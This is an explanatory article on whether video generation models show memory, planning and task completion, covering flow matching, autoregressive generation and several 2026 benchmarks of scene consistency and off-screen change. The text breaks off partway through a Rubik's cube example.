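# Do Video Generation Models Show Memory, Planning and Task Completion Relevant to General Intelligence?

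## What is a video generation model, and what would count as memory, planning or finishing a task?

A video generation model is a neural network that produces video from a text prompt, a still image, earlier frames or a mixture of these. The first large text-to-video models appeared in 2022. Models from late 2026 can produce half a minute of photorealistic video, with matching sound, in a single run. Most paying users work in advertising, film and social media, but the models also interest people who study machine intelligence, because predicting what a camera will show next should in principle require keeping track of where things are, how they move and what an action will lead to. Some researchers conclude that good enough video prediction is a step towards general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to learn and carry out most of the tasks a person can, including unfamiliar ones.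 Others think that training on video produces models that can make video look right but can do little else. Choosing between these views requires some understanding of how the models work, and definitions of memory, planning and task completion strict enough that a model could fail to meet them.

### From noise to a clip

Five seconds of raw video at 720p and 24 frames per second contains 120 frames of 921,600 pixels, or about 330 million colour values, three for each pixel. To reduce the amount of data, most current models work on a compressed version. Developers first train an encoder, which compresses a video into a much smaller grid of numbers called latents, and a decoder, which turns latents back into frames. Each position in the grid represents a small patch of the picture, usually across several consecutive frames.

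To make a new clip, the software fills an empty grid with random noise, then removes the noise over a series of denoising steps. This process is called diffusion. At each step, a large network called the backbone receives the noisy numbers, the current noise level and the user's prompt or starting image. It outputs a direction in which to change the numbers so that they look slightly more like a real video, and the software changes them slightly in that direction. The software repeats this, often tens of times, until the noise is gone. The decoder then turns the grid into frames.

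Most current models use a variant called flow matching, and its mathematics is short. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ViDecide*, a paper on getting video models to solve puzzles, give the standard form. Take a clean video $x_0$ (in practice its latents), random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ this is the clean video and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. As $t$ rises, $x_t$ travels in a straight line from one to the other, with velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. Training consists of showing the network $v_\theta$ many such mixtures, along with the conditioning information $h$ (the prompt, the first frame), and adjusting it to predict that velocity. The quantity to minimise is the average squared error:

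$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t; h) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2$$

Generation follows the line backwards, from noise at $t=1$ to $t=0$. Each step of size $\Delta$ replaces $x$ with $x - \Delta\, v_\theta$.

The model takes many small steps, even though the path is straight, because pure noise fits every video that matches the prompt. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then an average over all those videos, so a single jump would produce a blur. Each small step moves the grid towards some of those videos, which narrows the next average. The early, high-noise steps therefore determine much of what happens in the clip, and the late ones mostly fill in texture. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that at low noise the input already shows most of the answer and the network only has to repair it locally, while at high noise the network has to infer what comes next.

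### All frames together, or in order

In the procedure just described, the grid covers the whole clip, and the backbone processes every frame at every denoising step. This is called bidirectional generation because the last frame can influence the first as easily as the reverse. It helps with smoothness, but the length of the clip has to be fixed before generation starts. The procedure also doesn't make frame 40 a consequence of frame 39, since training only makes neighbouring frames likely to agree.

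Autoregressive generation produces frames, or short chunks of them, in time order. If $X_i$ is the $i$-th chunk, $o_0$ the starting picture and $c$ the prompt, the probability of a whole video with frames $o_1$ to $o_T$ becomes a product:

$$p(o_{1:T} \mid o_0, c) = \prod_i p(X_i \mid X_{<i},\, o_0,\, c)$$

The model can still generate each chunk from noise by diffusion, but it finishes each one before starting the next. Because it builds on its own output, a mistake in one chunk becomes part of the history behind all later chunks.

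Many products combine the two methods. They generate all the frames of a clip together, then extend it with a second clip that takes the end of the first as input. The length of that input matters for memory. According to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, the model uses up to 10 seconds of earlier footage when it extends a scene, while its predecessors used only the final second. If a person left the frame eleven seconds before the end of the first clip, they don't appear in the footage the model receives, so it has nothing to recreate their face from unless the user supplies that person again in the prompt or as a reference image.

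Steering a scene while it runs requires some form of autoregressive generation, because a model can't generate frame 200 jointly with frame 1 when frame 200 depends on a button the user hasn't pressed yet. A video generation model that responds to actions or camera controls as it runs is called a video world model. Researchers dispute whether video generators deserve that name, so for now it means only that the video responds. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a typical construction, in which the company built on its clip generator, Gen-4.5, to make a model that generates video frame by frame in real time and accepts camera movements, robot commands or audio as control signals.

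Google DeepMind has tested having a software agent, SIMA, act in place of a person inside worlds generated by its Genie 3 model. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* reports that the simulation received the agent's actions but no information about its goals. Any planning is therefore SIMA's, and the video model only has to generate the results of those actions.

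### The leading systems in late 2026

ByteDance's Seedance line has the strongest position among clip generators. In *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, a Chinese financial news report from September, 杨 writes that Seedance quickly became dominant after OpenAI shut down its Sora project, and that version 2.5 is now the first choice of many creators. The previous version, Seedance 2.0, led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for image-to-video models with sound, as Kobsik (2026) noted in August in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) presents version 2.5 as a tool for whole stories with several linked shots. Seedance 3.0 may follow in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

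Google seems to have moved on from the Veo name. It introduced Gemini Omni in May 2026, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video* treated it as a step up from Veo 3.1, then Google's current generator. The newest Omni model came out on 5 November. According to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), Google admits that the model still struggles with fast sports action and complex physics.

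The main video world models are Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October, and Runway's GWM Worlds 2, the second version of its explorable worlds. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) advertises continuous 720p video at 24 frames per second, which users steer by moving the camera and typing actions such as a sword slash or a flood.

| System | Type | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | clip generator | 30 seconds, extendable to several minutes | ByteDance Seed |
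| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | clip generator | 30 seconds, extendable to 2 minutes | 杨 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | clip generator | 3 to 15 seconds | Mediasat |
| GWM Worlds 2 (Runway) | video world model | no preset length | Runway |

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives "a few minutes" as the limit on continuous interaction. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. A session can evidently continue after the scene stops being reliable, so Runway's "no preset length" refers only to running time and implies nothing about memory.

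### What would count

Static memory means keeping people, objects and places unchanged after they leave the picture and return. To test it, an experimenter shows a scene, turns the camera until the target is completely out of view, waits, turns back and compares. A model that has kept no information about a kitchen can still generate a plausible one when the camera turns back, because its training videos contain similar kitchens. So the target should have details that the rest of the scene does not imply, such as a blue cup on the third of five hooks. The test should also exclude reference images. Mediasat reports that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash keeps faces and packaging text steady through a clip when users supply pictures of them, but copying a face from a photograph requires no memory of earlier footage.

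Dynamic memory is keeping correct track of things that change while they are out of view. Suppose a tap is filling a tall jug, the water rises one centimetre a second, and the camera turns away. After four seconds the level should be four centimetres higher, and after eight seconds it should be eight centimetres higher. A model that shows the jug exactly as it was passes a test of static memory but fails this one. A model that always shows a somewhat fuller jug, however long the camera was away, is much harder to detect because any single video looks fine. The experimenter has to run the same scene with absences of different lengths and check that the rise in water level matches the time away.

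Planning here means choosing early steps for the sake of later ones. Many puzzles do not require it. In an open maze, for example, heading toward the exit at every turn may be enough. Sokoban requires planning because the player must push boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so the puzzle can become unsolvable many moves before the failure is visible. A good test includes dead ends like this, and uses new layouts so that copying a solution from the training data does not help. This definition of planning depends only on the moves in the finished video, so it also applies to bidirectional models, which do not generate the moves in order.

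A video can also show a plan that the video model didn't produce. In a robotics demonstration that Google DeepMind describes, another model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed multi-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. The result shows a robot working through a sensible sequence. Genie 4 had to render each step convincingly, but the sequence came from Gemini, so the demonstration is not evidence that Genie 4 can plan.

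Zhang and colleagues define task completion in a way that a computer can check. They treat a video as a series of states $\tau = (o_0, o_1, \dots, o_T)$ and give it a score $R(\tau)$ of 1 if it reaches the goal and every change from one state to the next obeys the rules of the task, and 0 otherwise. The strict success rate is the share of videos that score 1. Long tasks are harder to pass under this measure. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. Still, a video with even one illegal move in a puzzle, or one block passing through a robot's hand, is not a solution.

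This definition excludes a smooth video that reaches the right final frame through impossible steps. Zhang and colleagues show an example from Seedance 2.5, which was given a puzzle with a target arrangement and reached it through moves that no physical piece could make. A test of the last frame alone would have counted this as a success. They print only one example, which they chose, and three of them work at the research arm of Kling, a competitor of Seedance. The example is therefore better evidence that this kind of failure exists than of how often it occurs in Seedance's videos.

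The usual ways of ranking video models would miss most of this. On a preference leaderboard, people compare clips made from the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. They have little reason to check which hook the cup is on, and most prompts, such as "a singer walks on stage", have no correct answer to check against. Automatic scores miss much the same things. Fréchet video distance, a common one, compares the statistics of a large batch of generated clips with those of real footage, so showing the wrong kettle in a kitchen would not worsen the score.

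Comparing each frame with a true recording is a better test, but it weights errors by area. A game piece 40 pixels square covers less than 0.2% of a 720p frame, so an illegal move barely changes the score, while a correct solution by a different route scores worse throughout the clip. The flow-matching objective has a similar weakness, because it averages squared error over the whole grid of latents and has no separate term for whether a move was legal. Training can therefore keep reducing this error, and clips can keep looking better, without the model making legal moves more often.

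## Does a generated scene stay the same when the camera looks away and returns?

The better video world models usually reproduce a recognisable version of a scene when the camera turns away for a few seconds and returns. The match gets worse with each return, and is worse still when the camera returns to the scene from a new position. Models vary enormously, probably in part because they store and retrieve earlier frames differently.

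### Why scenes drift

When an autoregressive model generates a new chunk, it can use its trained weights to produce a plausible kitchen, but only its record of earlier frames contains information about the particular kitchen it has already shown. In most models, the backbone reads this record through attention, in which each position in the new chunk receives a weighted mix of information from stored positions, with the most weight on those that match it best.

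Attention takes more computation as the record grows, so developers often cap the record. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMemBench*, tried such a cap on an open model, LingBot-World v2. At any moment the model could use twelve recent latent frames, roughly three seconds of video, and four fixed ones, normally from the start. It could not use any frames in between.

Other designs keep a summary of the whole past. SANA-WM, a fairly small open model, relies partly on a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the network updates as the video goes on. Reading this state takes the same amount of computation however long the video runs, but ten minutes of history has to fit into the same space as ten seconds. Fine details, such as which hook the blue cup was on, are likely to be lost first.

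Even a complete, uncompressed record of earlier frames would not prevent drift, because everything in it after the opening image is the model's own output. If the blue cup comes out slightly green on the first return, later chunks draw on both versions, and the greenish one is more recent. The camera's direction can drift too. If it turns 80 degrees when the user asked for 90, then turns 90 degrees back, it ends up 10 degrees away from where it started.

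### The remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep all earlier frames available. The hundredth chunk then has to attend to about a hundred chunks, so the total attention work grows with the square of the video's length. On LingBot-World v2, Zhou and colleagues found that generating a 31-second video took an average of 322 seconds with the full history and 260 seconds with the capped history. The gap would widen in longer videos.

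Another method takes less computation. The software stores each past frame with the camera's position and direction, uses these to find the frames that overlap the view it is about to generate, and adds only those to the context. HY-WorldPlay and Matrix-Game 3, two open models that do well in the tests below, both retrieve frames this way. Zhou and colleagues added the same kind of retrieval to LingBot-World v2 without retraining it. They kept the context at its capped size but replaced eight of the twelve recent latent frames with older ones that overlapped the coming view.

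| What LingBot-World v2 could use | Face identity | Object appearance | Scene appearance | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.534 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 322 |
| Recent frames and overlapping views | 0.547 | 0.531 | 0.687 | 263 |
| Recent frames only | 0.392 | 0.426 | 0.610 | 260 |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely a return matches the opening view. Retrieval recovered most of the score lost with the recent-frames window and added about two seconds. It scored higher than the full history on faces and returned the camera to the right viewpoint more often (65% of returns, against 58%). A plausible reason is that a full history also contains many irrelevant or damaged frames.

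To retrieve old frames, the software has to store them and needs a camera position for each one. An ordinary text-to-video generator doesn't have these positions. If the camera in the video turns less than the commands specify, a lookup based on those commands returns frames for the wrong view.

*Learning to Retrieve* (2026) describes a way to train the network to do the lookup itself instead of using a fixed rule like camera overlap. The method, L2R, keeps the past in a recurrent state $s$. At each position $t$ in the latent video, the network computes its context $c_t$ from the state at the previous position: $c_t = (1 - r_t + r_t\gamma_t)\,s_{t-1}$. The trigger $r_t$ is 1 when retrieval is on and 0 when it is off. With retrieval on, the network multiplies the state by a gate $\gamma_t$, which depends on the camera's pose and selects which parts of the state to use; otherwise it uses the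 state unchanged. Training the trigger requires labels, which the finished model doesn't need. To create them, the developers estimate the depth of every training frame, place each patch of the picture in 3D space, and set the label to 1 wherever something reappears after leaving the view or being hidden.

In a test that replays known camera paths, L2R's frames reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14.74 decibels against the true footage, compared with 13.71 for the best rival and 12.54 for an established method that retrieves frames by camera overlap. L2R's typical pixel error was about 18% of the full brightness range, down from about 21% for the best rival but still far from the true footage. When the camera closed a loop, the two had almost the same signal-to-noise ratio. L2R requires the labelled data and further training with most of the backbone's attention layers replaced, and its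 state still has a fixed size.

Matrix-Game 3.5 keeps an explicit 3D record of past frames. It estimates how far away each surface in a frame is, gives every patch of the frame a position in space, and projects the patches into the upcoming view. Where patches overlap, it keeps the nearest surface. The backbone then generates the new frame using this rough projection as a guide.

*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two Matrix-Game versions on views from new positions. The relative error in estimated depth fell from 0.51 in version 3 to 0.44 in version 3.5, but content similarity also fell, from 0.75 to 0.57. The paper measured similarity with DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing what it shows, and a score of 1 means an identical description. The newer model was therefore more accurate on layout but worse on contents. The versions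 may differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about 3D records in general. *Learning to Retrieve* points out that with these records, any mistake in the depth estimates goes straight into the video. A record of fixed surfaces also has no obvious way to represent changes that continue off camera, such as a tap that keeps running.

### How a still or blurry video scores well

Most memory scores compare the frame after the camera returns with the frame before it looked away. A model can score well on this comparison without remembering the scene. If it doesn't turn the camera when instructed, every frame looks like the first, so the final frame matches almost perfectly. Blur can also raise the score, because two versions of a bookshelf, for example, differ mostly in fine detail, and blur removes that detail from both.

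Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this by comparing each video with itself. They use 100 starting scenes and three routes, which makes 300 test cases. For each return they measure the similarity $s$ of three pairs of frames from the same video. One pair is the original view and the return. A baseline pair is the same distance apart in time but involves no return. A short-range pair lies only a few frames apart. They then calculate

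$$\text{gain} = s_{\text{return}} - s_{\text{baseline}}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{s_{\text{return}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{short}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A frozen video has a high return score and an equally high baseline, so its gain is about zero. A ratio of 0 means that frames of a place before the camera left and after it returned were no more alike than frames from any other two moments in the video, and a ratio of 1 means that they were as alike as frames a moment apart.

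Subtracting the baseline can change which videos appear to show more memory. Gu and colleagues sorted one model's videos by how much they moved. On content similarity, the slow videos scored 0.916 on return against a baseline of 0.861, and the fast ones scored 0.691 against 0.620. The fast videos therefore showed slightly more memory, with a gain of 0.071 compared with 0.055, even though their raw score was much lower. Blurring the fast videos afterwards could not have added any memory, but it raised their raw return score on structural similarity, a standard comparison of small image regions, from 0.452 to 0.550. The gain rose only from 0.044 to 0.053.

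DreamX-World-Memo had the highest overall ratio of the seven video models at 0.706, followed by HY-WorldPlay (0.485), Matrix-Game 3 (0.403) and Lyra-2 (0.310). Two LingBot versions scored 0.141 and 0.100, and SANA-WM scored 0.016, which is almost no memory by this measure. WonderWorld, which builds a 3D scene and renders it, scored 1.51 as a reference point. The top four video models all retrieve past frames, which fits the LingBot experiment, but they also differ from the others in size and training. Gu and colleagues belong to the Alibaba team that made DreamX-World-Memo, so its first place needs independent confirmation.

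The ratio is also a noisy measure. Across 210 videos, its rank correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.547, compared with 0.594 for raw similarity. When Gu and colleagues adjusted for motion, camera control and route, the correlations fell to 0.106 for the ratio and 0.221 for raw similarity. The ratio is most useful alongside the raw score, to check whether a high raw score comes from stillness.

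### Repeated returns

WorldMemBench, published in October 2026, contains 260 test cases. Sixty test whether events continue off screen, and 200 test whether people, objects and surroundings stay as they were. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, which generated videos of about 20 to 35 seconds. In some cases the camera turns left and back two or three times. In others it turns left and back, then up and back, or travels around a square.

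Every return is scored against the same reference from the start of the video, so small changes to a face add up over successive returns. If each return were compared only with the one before, the face would look fairly consistent. A person or object that fails to reappear scores zero.

| Model | Face identity | Object appearance | Object shape | Scene appearance | Scene 3D structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
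| HY-WorldPlay | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.761 | 0.947 | 0.619 |
| Evoke | 0.550 | 0.710 | 0.651 | 0.762 | 0.400 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.483 | 0.612 | 0.518 | 0.782 | 0.423 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.534 | 0.564 | 0.506 | 0.694 | 0.253 |
| LingBot-World | 0.393 | 0.448 | 0.418 | 0.728 | 0.364 |
| YUME | 0.298 | 0.531 | 0.449 | 0.682 | 0.347 |
| DreamX-World | 0.286 | 0.569 | 0.491 | 0.610 | 0.105 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.019 | 0.471 | 0.457 | 0.620 | 0.390 |
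| SANA-WM | 0.134 | 0.328 | 0.314 | 0.537 | 0.367 |

HY-WorldPlay leads every column, and also the two static measures left out here. These are raw similarity scores, so it could lead because little moves in its videos. The camera did move, at least in the tests of surroundings, turning 30 degrees or more away in 99.2% of HY-WorldPlay's returns and coming back to within 30 degrees in 99.4%. But the scenes themselves may be unusually still, since the model started only 19 of the 60 events that the off-screen tests called for.

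Matrix-Game 3.5's score of 0.019 for faces mostly reflects a lack of usable faces to compare, rather than changes in people's appearance. The tracking software could confirm both a departure and a valid face on return in only 3.5% of cases. DreamX-World finishes near the bottom, but Zhou and colleagues tested a version that attends to its full history, while the version that won on R2M-Bench retrieves overlapping views. *WorldMemBench* shares several authors with the LingBot models, which finish mid-table here.

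Generated scenes became less consistent when the camera turned left and back three times in a row, a decline that a test with a single return would miss. Between the first return and the third, the average score across nine models fell by 0.229 for object appearance, 0.217 for face identity, 0.205 for object shape and 0.196 for the scene's 3D structure. All nine models did worse on the third return than on the first on nearly every measure.

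Some of the decline comes from poor steering. The average camera error also grew with each return, and a camera pointing the wrong way shows different things even if the model has preserved the scene. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the surroundings using only cases where the camera had clearly left and had come back to within 30 degrees each time. The scene appearance score still fell by 0.152, compared with 0.161 in all cases, so steering explains little of that drop. Steering may explain more of the decline for people. In cases where the tracker could follow everyone through all three returns, the face identity score fell by 0.110, about half as much as without that filter. However, the filter also removes videos in which someone vanished, which is a failure of memory.

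Scene appearance deteriorated more when the camera's second turn was in a new direction. When the camera turned left and back twice, the scene appearance score fell by 0.126 between the first return and the second. When the second turn was up and back instead, it fell by 0.278. A second left turn mostly shows areas the model has already generated, but an upward turn requires it to generate a ceiling or sky, which adds new material to the record it uses to rebuild the original view.

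Steering also contributes, since Matrix-Game 3's rotation error was 2.7 times as large on the route with the upward turn. But even among cases where the camera returned acceptably, the extra drop still averaged 0.128, with models ranging from 0.368 for the first LingBot-World to 0.002 for Evoke.

### Returning from a new position

Even with these filters, each model in WorldMemBench has to remember a video that it generated itself. That video may be clear for one model and blurred for another, so a low score could mean that the model forgot the scene or that it accurately reproduced errors from its own earlier video. SceneMemBench, from November 2026, separates these possibilities. Si and colleagues recorded 600 camera journeys through 33 scenes in Unreal Engine, a program for building games. They give every model the same recorded footage up to a fixed point, stored in whatever form of memory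 the model normally uses. The model generates only the last 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, and the researchers compare its final frame with the recorded one.

They also checked how much of the score a model could earn by guessing. On 48 of the journeys, Matrix-Game 3 reached a content similarity of 0.834 with the full history and 0.561 with only the last frame before the test. A plausible guess can therefore earn much of the score, and memory accounts for the remaining 0.27. All six models in this check did better with the full history, by between 0.08 and 0.27.

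In half of the test types, the camera returns to a view already shown in the true footage. In the others, it films an object from one place, travels 18 to 28 metres and then films the object from a new position. Returning to an earlier view is easier because the model can, in effect, copy an old frame. Copying doesn't work from a new position, because the object has to appear at a different size and from a different side, with different things in front of it. The model can only generate that view if it has kept some information about where things are in space.

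Averaged over six open models, content similarity was 0.784 for seen views after a rotation and 0.596 for new views, and the relative error in depth rose from 0.364 to 0.575. Distance travelled alone doesn't explain the gap, because average similarity was 0.880 in 80 additional journeys where the camera moved away and then returned to a seen view. But the new-view tests have longer histories, so the longer wait may explain some of the gap.

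Si and colleagues also ran 60 full interactions, in which each model generates the whole journey from a single image. They tested Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster, both web services, only in these. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a vision-language model, scored how far the first and last frames showed the same place. The two halves of the table use different measures, so scores are best compared within a column.

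| Model | True history, seen view | True history, new view | Own history, seen view | Own history, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | not tested | not tested | 0.947 | 0.770 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.847 | 0.699 | 0.907 | 0.717 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.881 | 0.754 | 0.857 | 0.633 |
| Happy Oyster | not tested | not tested | 0.833 | 0.637 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.775 | 0.569 | 0.683 | 0.243 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.776 | 0.557 | 0.390 | 0.413 |
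| SANA-WM | 0.627 | 0.332 | 0.267 | 0.337 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.801 | 0.663 | 0.193 | 0.213 |

Zing-World 0.5 is the clearest example of a model whose main problem lies outside storage, since it ranked third of six on both seen and new views when given true footage but last when it used its own. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best average depth accuracy on new views when its 3D record came from true footage, but in full interactions its geometry score on new views was only 0.130. Errors in the frames it generates could explain this by corrupting the 3D record, although Si and colleagues did not isolate the cause. In full interactions that started from 25 handheld videos of real places, Matrix-Game 3.5 was again weak on new views, scoring 0.100 for showing the same place, compared with 0.943 on seen views.

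Genie 3 has the highest average on every measure in the full interactions. Its lead over HY-WorldPlay in showing the same place could be due to chance, but its leads in appearance and geometry are too large for that. Its geometry score was 0.820 for seen views but only 0.520 for new ones. It was lowest, at 0.300, when the camera moved forward, turned round and looked back the way it had come. For that movement, the judge's preferences on geometry matched those of human annotators in only 62% of comparisons, against 76% overall, so the exact score deserves little weight. The judge and Genie 3 are also both Google models, which is a weakness of the evaluation.

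Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) also start from recorded footage in *MIND*, an earlier benchmark of 250 videos made in Unreal Engine. They tested only two models, one of them their own. Giving their model past frames reduced its error against the recorded continuation by about 5% in first-person videos and 2% in third-person ones. These gains are much smaller than those in SceneMemBench, probably in large part because the model attends to a window of only 25 frames, while the recorded histories average more than 1,000.

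### How long developers say the memory lasts

Google DeepMind's stated memory spans have grown from 10 to 20 seconds for Genie 2 in December 2024 to about a minute for Genie 3 in August 2025 and a reported two minutes for Genie 4. These spans are little guide to how closely a scene will match when the camera returns. Genie 3 scored its 0.520 for geometry within its stated span, since full interactions in SceneMemBench last a minute at most. Si and colleagues also print two selected failures in which the camera returns to a visibly different scene. A person exploring a scene might accept a doorway that has moved a metre, but the same error could be serious for a software agent that trains there and has to find its way back through the door.

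Ordinary users have had little chance to test the memory limit. Project Genie, the website that gives subscribers access to the models, opened in January 2026 with a 60-second cap on each session, about the same as Genie 3's stated memory. Google DeepMind said it capped sessions because each one ties up dedicated computing power and longer ones would add little to what it learns from testing. None of these benchmarks includes Genie 4, so they don't test its two-minute figure.

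## Do the models keep track of changes they cannot see?

Video models usually do not keep track of changes they cannot see. A model that can show an air mattress deflating in full view may leave it half full once the lights go out, and some of the models that preserve scenes best also show the least activity in them. The most controlled evidence, from a simulated Rubik's Cube, suggests that models easily learn the rules of change but have difficulty keeping track of hidden facts while generating pictures.

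### Why a good copy gives the wrong answer

If a tap fills a jug off camera, even a perfect copy of the earlier frame will show the wrong water level, so the model needs more than recall. Suppose a scene has a full state $s_t$, and the camera shows only part of it, $o_t = g(s_t)$. Between frames the state changes by some rule, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is whatever acts on the scene, such as the running tap. In a test of static memory, $f$ does not change the hidden part, so the model only has to recall it. In a test of dynamic memory, $f$ does change the hidden part, and the model has to apply $f$ repeatedly while that part is out of view.

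### Processes that stop when hidden

Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) built STEVO-Bench, presented in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, to test whether video models keep track of changes they cannot see. Each of its 225 tasks starts with a picture and a process, such as a hand tipping the first domino, rain falling into an empty bowl or a silkworm eating a leaf. Partway through, the process goes out of view. For ordinary clip generators, the prompt includes a curtain, a sheet of cardboard or the lights going out, while for camera-controlled models the camera turns away and back.

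Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, checks the results and excludes videos in which the process never started or was never fully hidden. A remaining video succeeds only if the process continued while hidden and obeyed physics, and the scene stayed coherent.

Google's Veo 3 had a success rate of 8.7%, and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro had 8.1%. Three open clip generators stayed below 1%, and all four camera-controlled models, including Genie 3, scored zero. Most videos failed because the process stopped while it was hidden. It continued in 17.4% of Veo 3's videos, 13.1% of Sora 2 Pro's and 2.9% of Genie 3's.

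Ma and colleagues also ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro with nothing blocking the view. The process progressed in 84.6% of these videos, compared with 17.4% when it was hidden, and fully succeeded in 46.2%, compared with 12.4%. The hidden figures are supposed to be averages over the two models, but the paper's separate results for them average 15.3% for progress and 8.4% for full success. The drop is large either way. Both models can evidently generate a deflating mattress, so most of the failures must have another cause. Some of the drop may come from the harder prompt, since a curtain falling in front of a half-finished process is probably rare in training videos.

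The progress check is also lenient because it accepts any hidden change in the right direction, however small. A model could therefore pass without matching the water level to how long the water was out of view.

### The stillest models and the best memories

HY-WorldPlay did best on every static measure in WorldMemBench but did badly on the benchmark's 60 off-screen events. For each event, Zhou and colleagues specify an opening state, an action and the state that should follow. The camera holds still while the event begins, then turns left, turns back and holds still again.

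A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores each video using every eighth frame. It first checks whether the event visibly began before the camera was due to leave. If it didn't, the video scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of eight yes-or-no questions that the video passes. These cover the event's progress when the camera returns, whether the change lasted, the final state, and cause and effect. A video generation model's overall score is therefore the share of events it started multiplied by its average score on those events.

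| Model | Events started, of 60 | Score once started | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World | 56 | 0.866 | 0.808 |
| YUME | 54 | 0.861 | 0.775 |
| Evoke | 49 | 0.865 | 0.706 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 53 | 0.788 | 0.696 |
| DreamX-World | 39 | 0.865 | 0.563 |
| SANA-WM | 35 | 0.711 | 0.415 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 19 | 0.928 | 0.294 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 23 | 0.625 | 0.240 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 3 | 0.917 | 0.046 |

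HY-WorldPlay started only 19 of the events (31.7%), but it has the highest score on those it started. Its weakness here is therefore in starting events, though those 19 may have been the easy ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with STEVO-Bench, where HY-WorldPlay showed no hidden progress in any video that counted and LingBot-World showed it in 3.4%. WorldMemBench is probably the more lenient test, because its instructions to the judge don't require the event to have left the picture. LingBot-World often fails to look away. It hid the process in only 35.6% of STEVO-Bench tasks, so some of its successes in WorldMemBench may have happened on screen. And because the camera holds still after returning, a video in which the event froze while hidden and then resumed could still pass several of the questions. I would give more weight to STEVO-Bench on whether change continues out of sight,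 and to WorldMemBench on whether a model produces change at all.

The same benchmark also gives some evidence that the models' trouble with off-screen events doesn't come from having too short a record of past frames. Restricting LingBot-World v2 to recent frames badly damaged its static memory, but its score on off-screen events fell only from 0.696 to 0.690. Adding retrieved views of the same place raised that score to 0.748, a small gain for a test with 60 events.

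*MBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between how well models keep a scene stable and how well they track changes in it. In its tests of six camera-controlled models, the camera moves until the target is out of view, waits for a fixed time and retraces its path. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how often a model produced the intended test with how well it then did, so a model gains little by failing to produce the test. The table compares scores for whether the scene's 3D layout stayed the same and whether an off-screen event had happened by the time the camera returned.

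| Model | Stable 3D layout | Off-screen change |
|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 83.9 | 49.5 |
| Infinite-World | 74.0 | 48.0 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 62.0 | 37.5 |
| Yume-1.5 | 51.9 | 97.9 |
| LingBot-World | 22.1 | 96.0 |
| Matrix-Game 2 | 14.8 | 10.0 |

The three models with the most stable layouts all score below 50 on change, and the two that score above 95 on change have much less stable layouts. Matrix-Game 2 is poor at both, so being weak at one doesn't guarantee being strong at the other. The scores for change are also less reliable than those for layout. Across the six models, their rank correlation with human preferences was 0.54, compared with 0.94 for layout.

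Training data may explain part of the pattern. Ma and colleagues point out that developers can easily get varied camera movements by rendering static 3D scenes. A model trained on many such videos may learn that when the camera moves, nothing else does. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by retraining a model on different data. Conversely, when Genie 3 and LingBot-World did generate an event, they tended to ignore the camera commands. In one video, the camera followed a rocket upwards even though the user had told it to turn right.

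Models tend to handle hidden movement better than hidden changes to an object that stays in place. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 models on events that either move something, such as a cat jumping onto a bed, or change it where it is, such as an object being folded. Changes in place lowered the score for the returned object's state by 0.068 on average, while movement raised it by 0.038. The gap was widest for Gen3C, which scored 0.711 on movement and 0.559 on changes in place. Gen3C builds a 3D record from earlier footage, which is little help in showing a towel that has since been folded.

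### A cube with three hidden faces

*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with exactly one right answer, whereas people can disagree about how far a match should have burned after five seconds. Each video starts with a solved 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. A fixed camera shows three of its six faces, or 12 of its 24 stickers. The prompt lists nine turns, and the model has to generate the 3.3 seconds of video in which they happen. Every turn rearranges the stickers in a fixed way, so the starting position and the list of turns determine the correct colours after each turn.

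Suppose the camera shows the front, top and right faces, and that the front is green, the top white and the hidden left face orange. Follow the green sticker at the upper right of the front face through three clockwise turns:

1. Turning the top layer carries the sticker round to the left face, out of view. It is now in the upper corner nearest the front.
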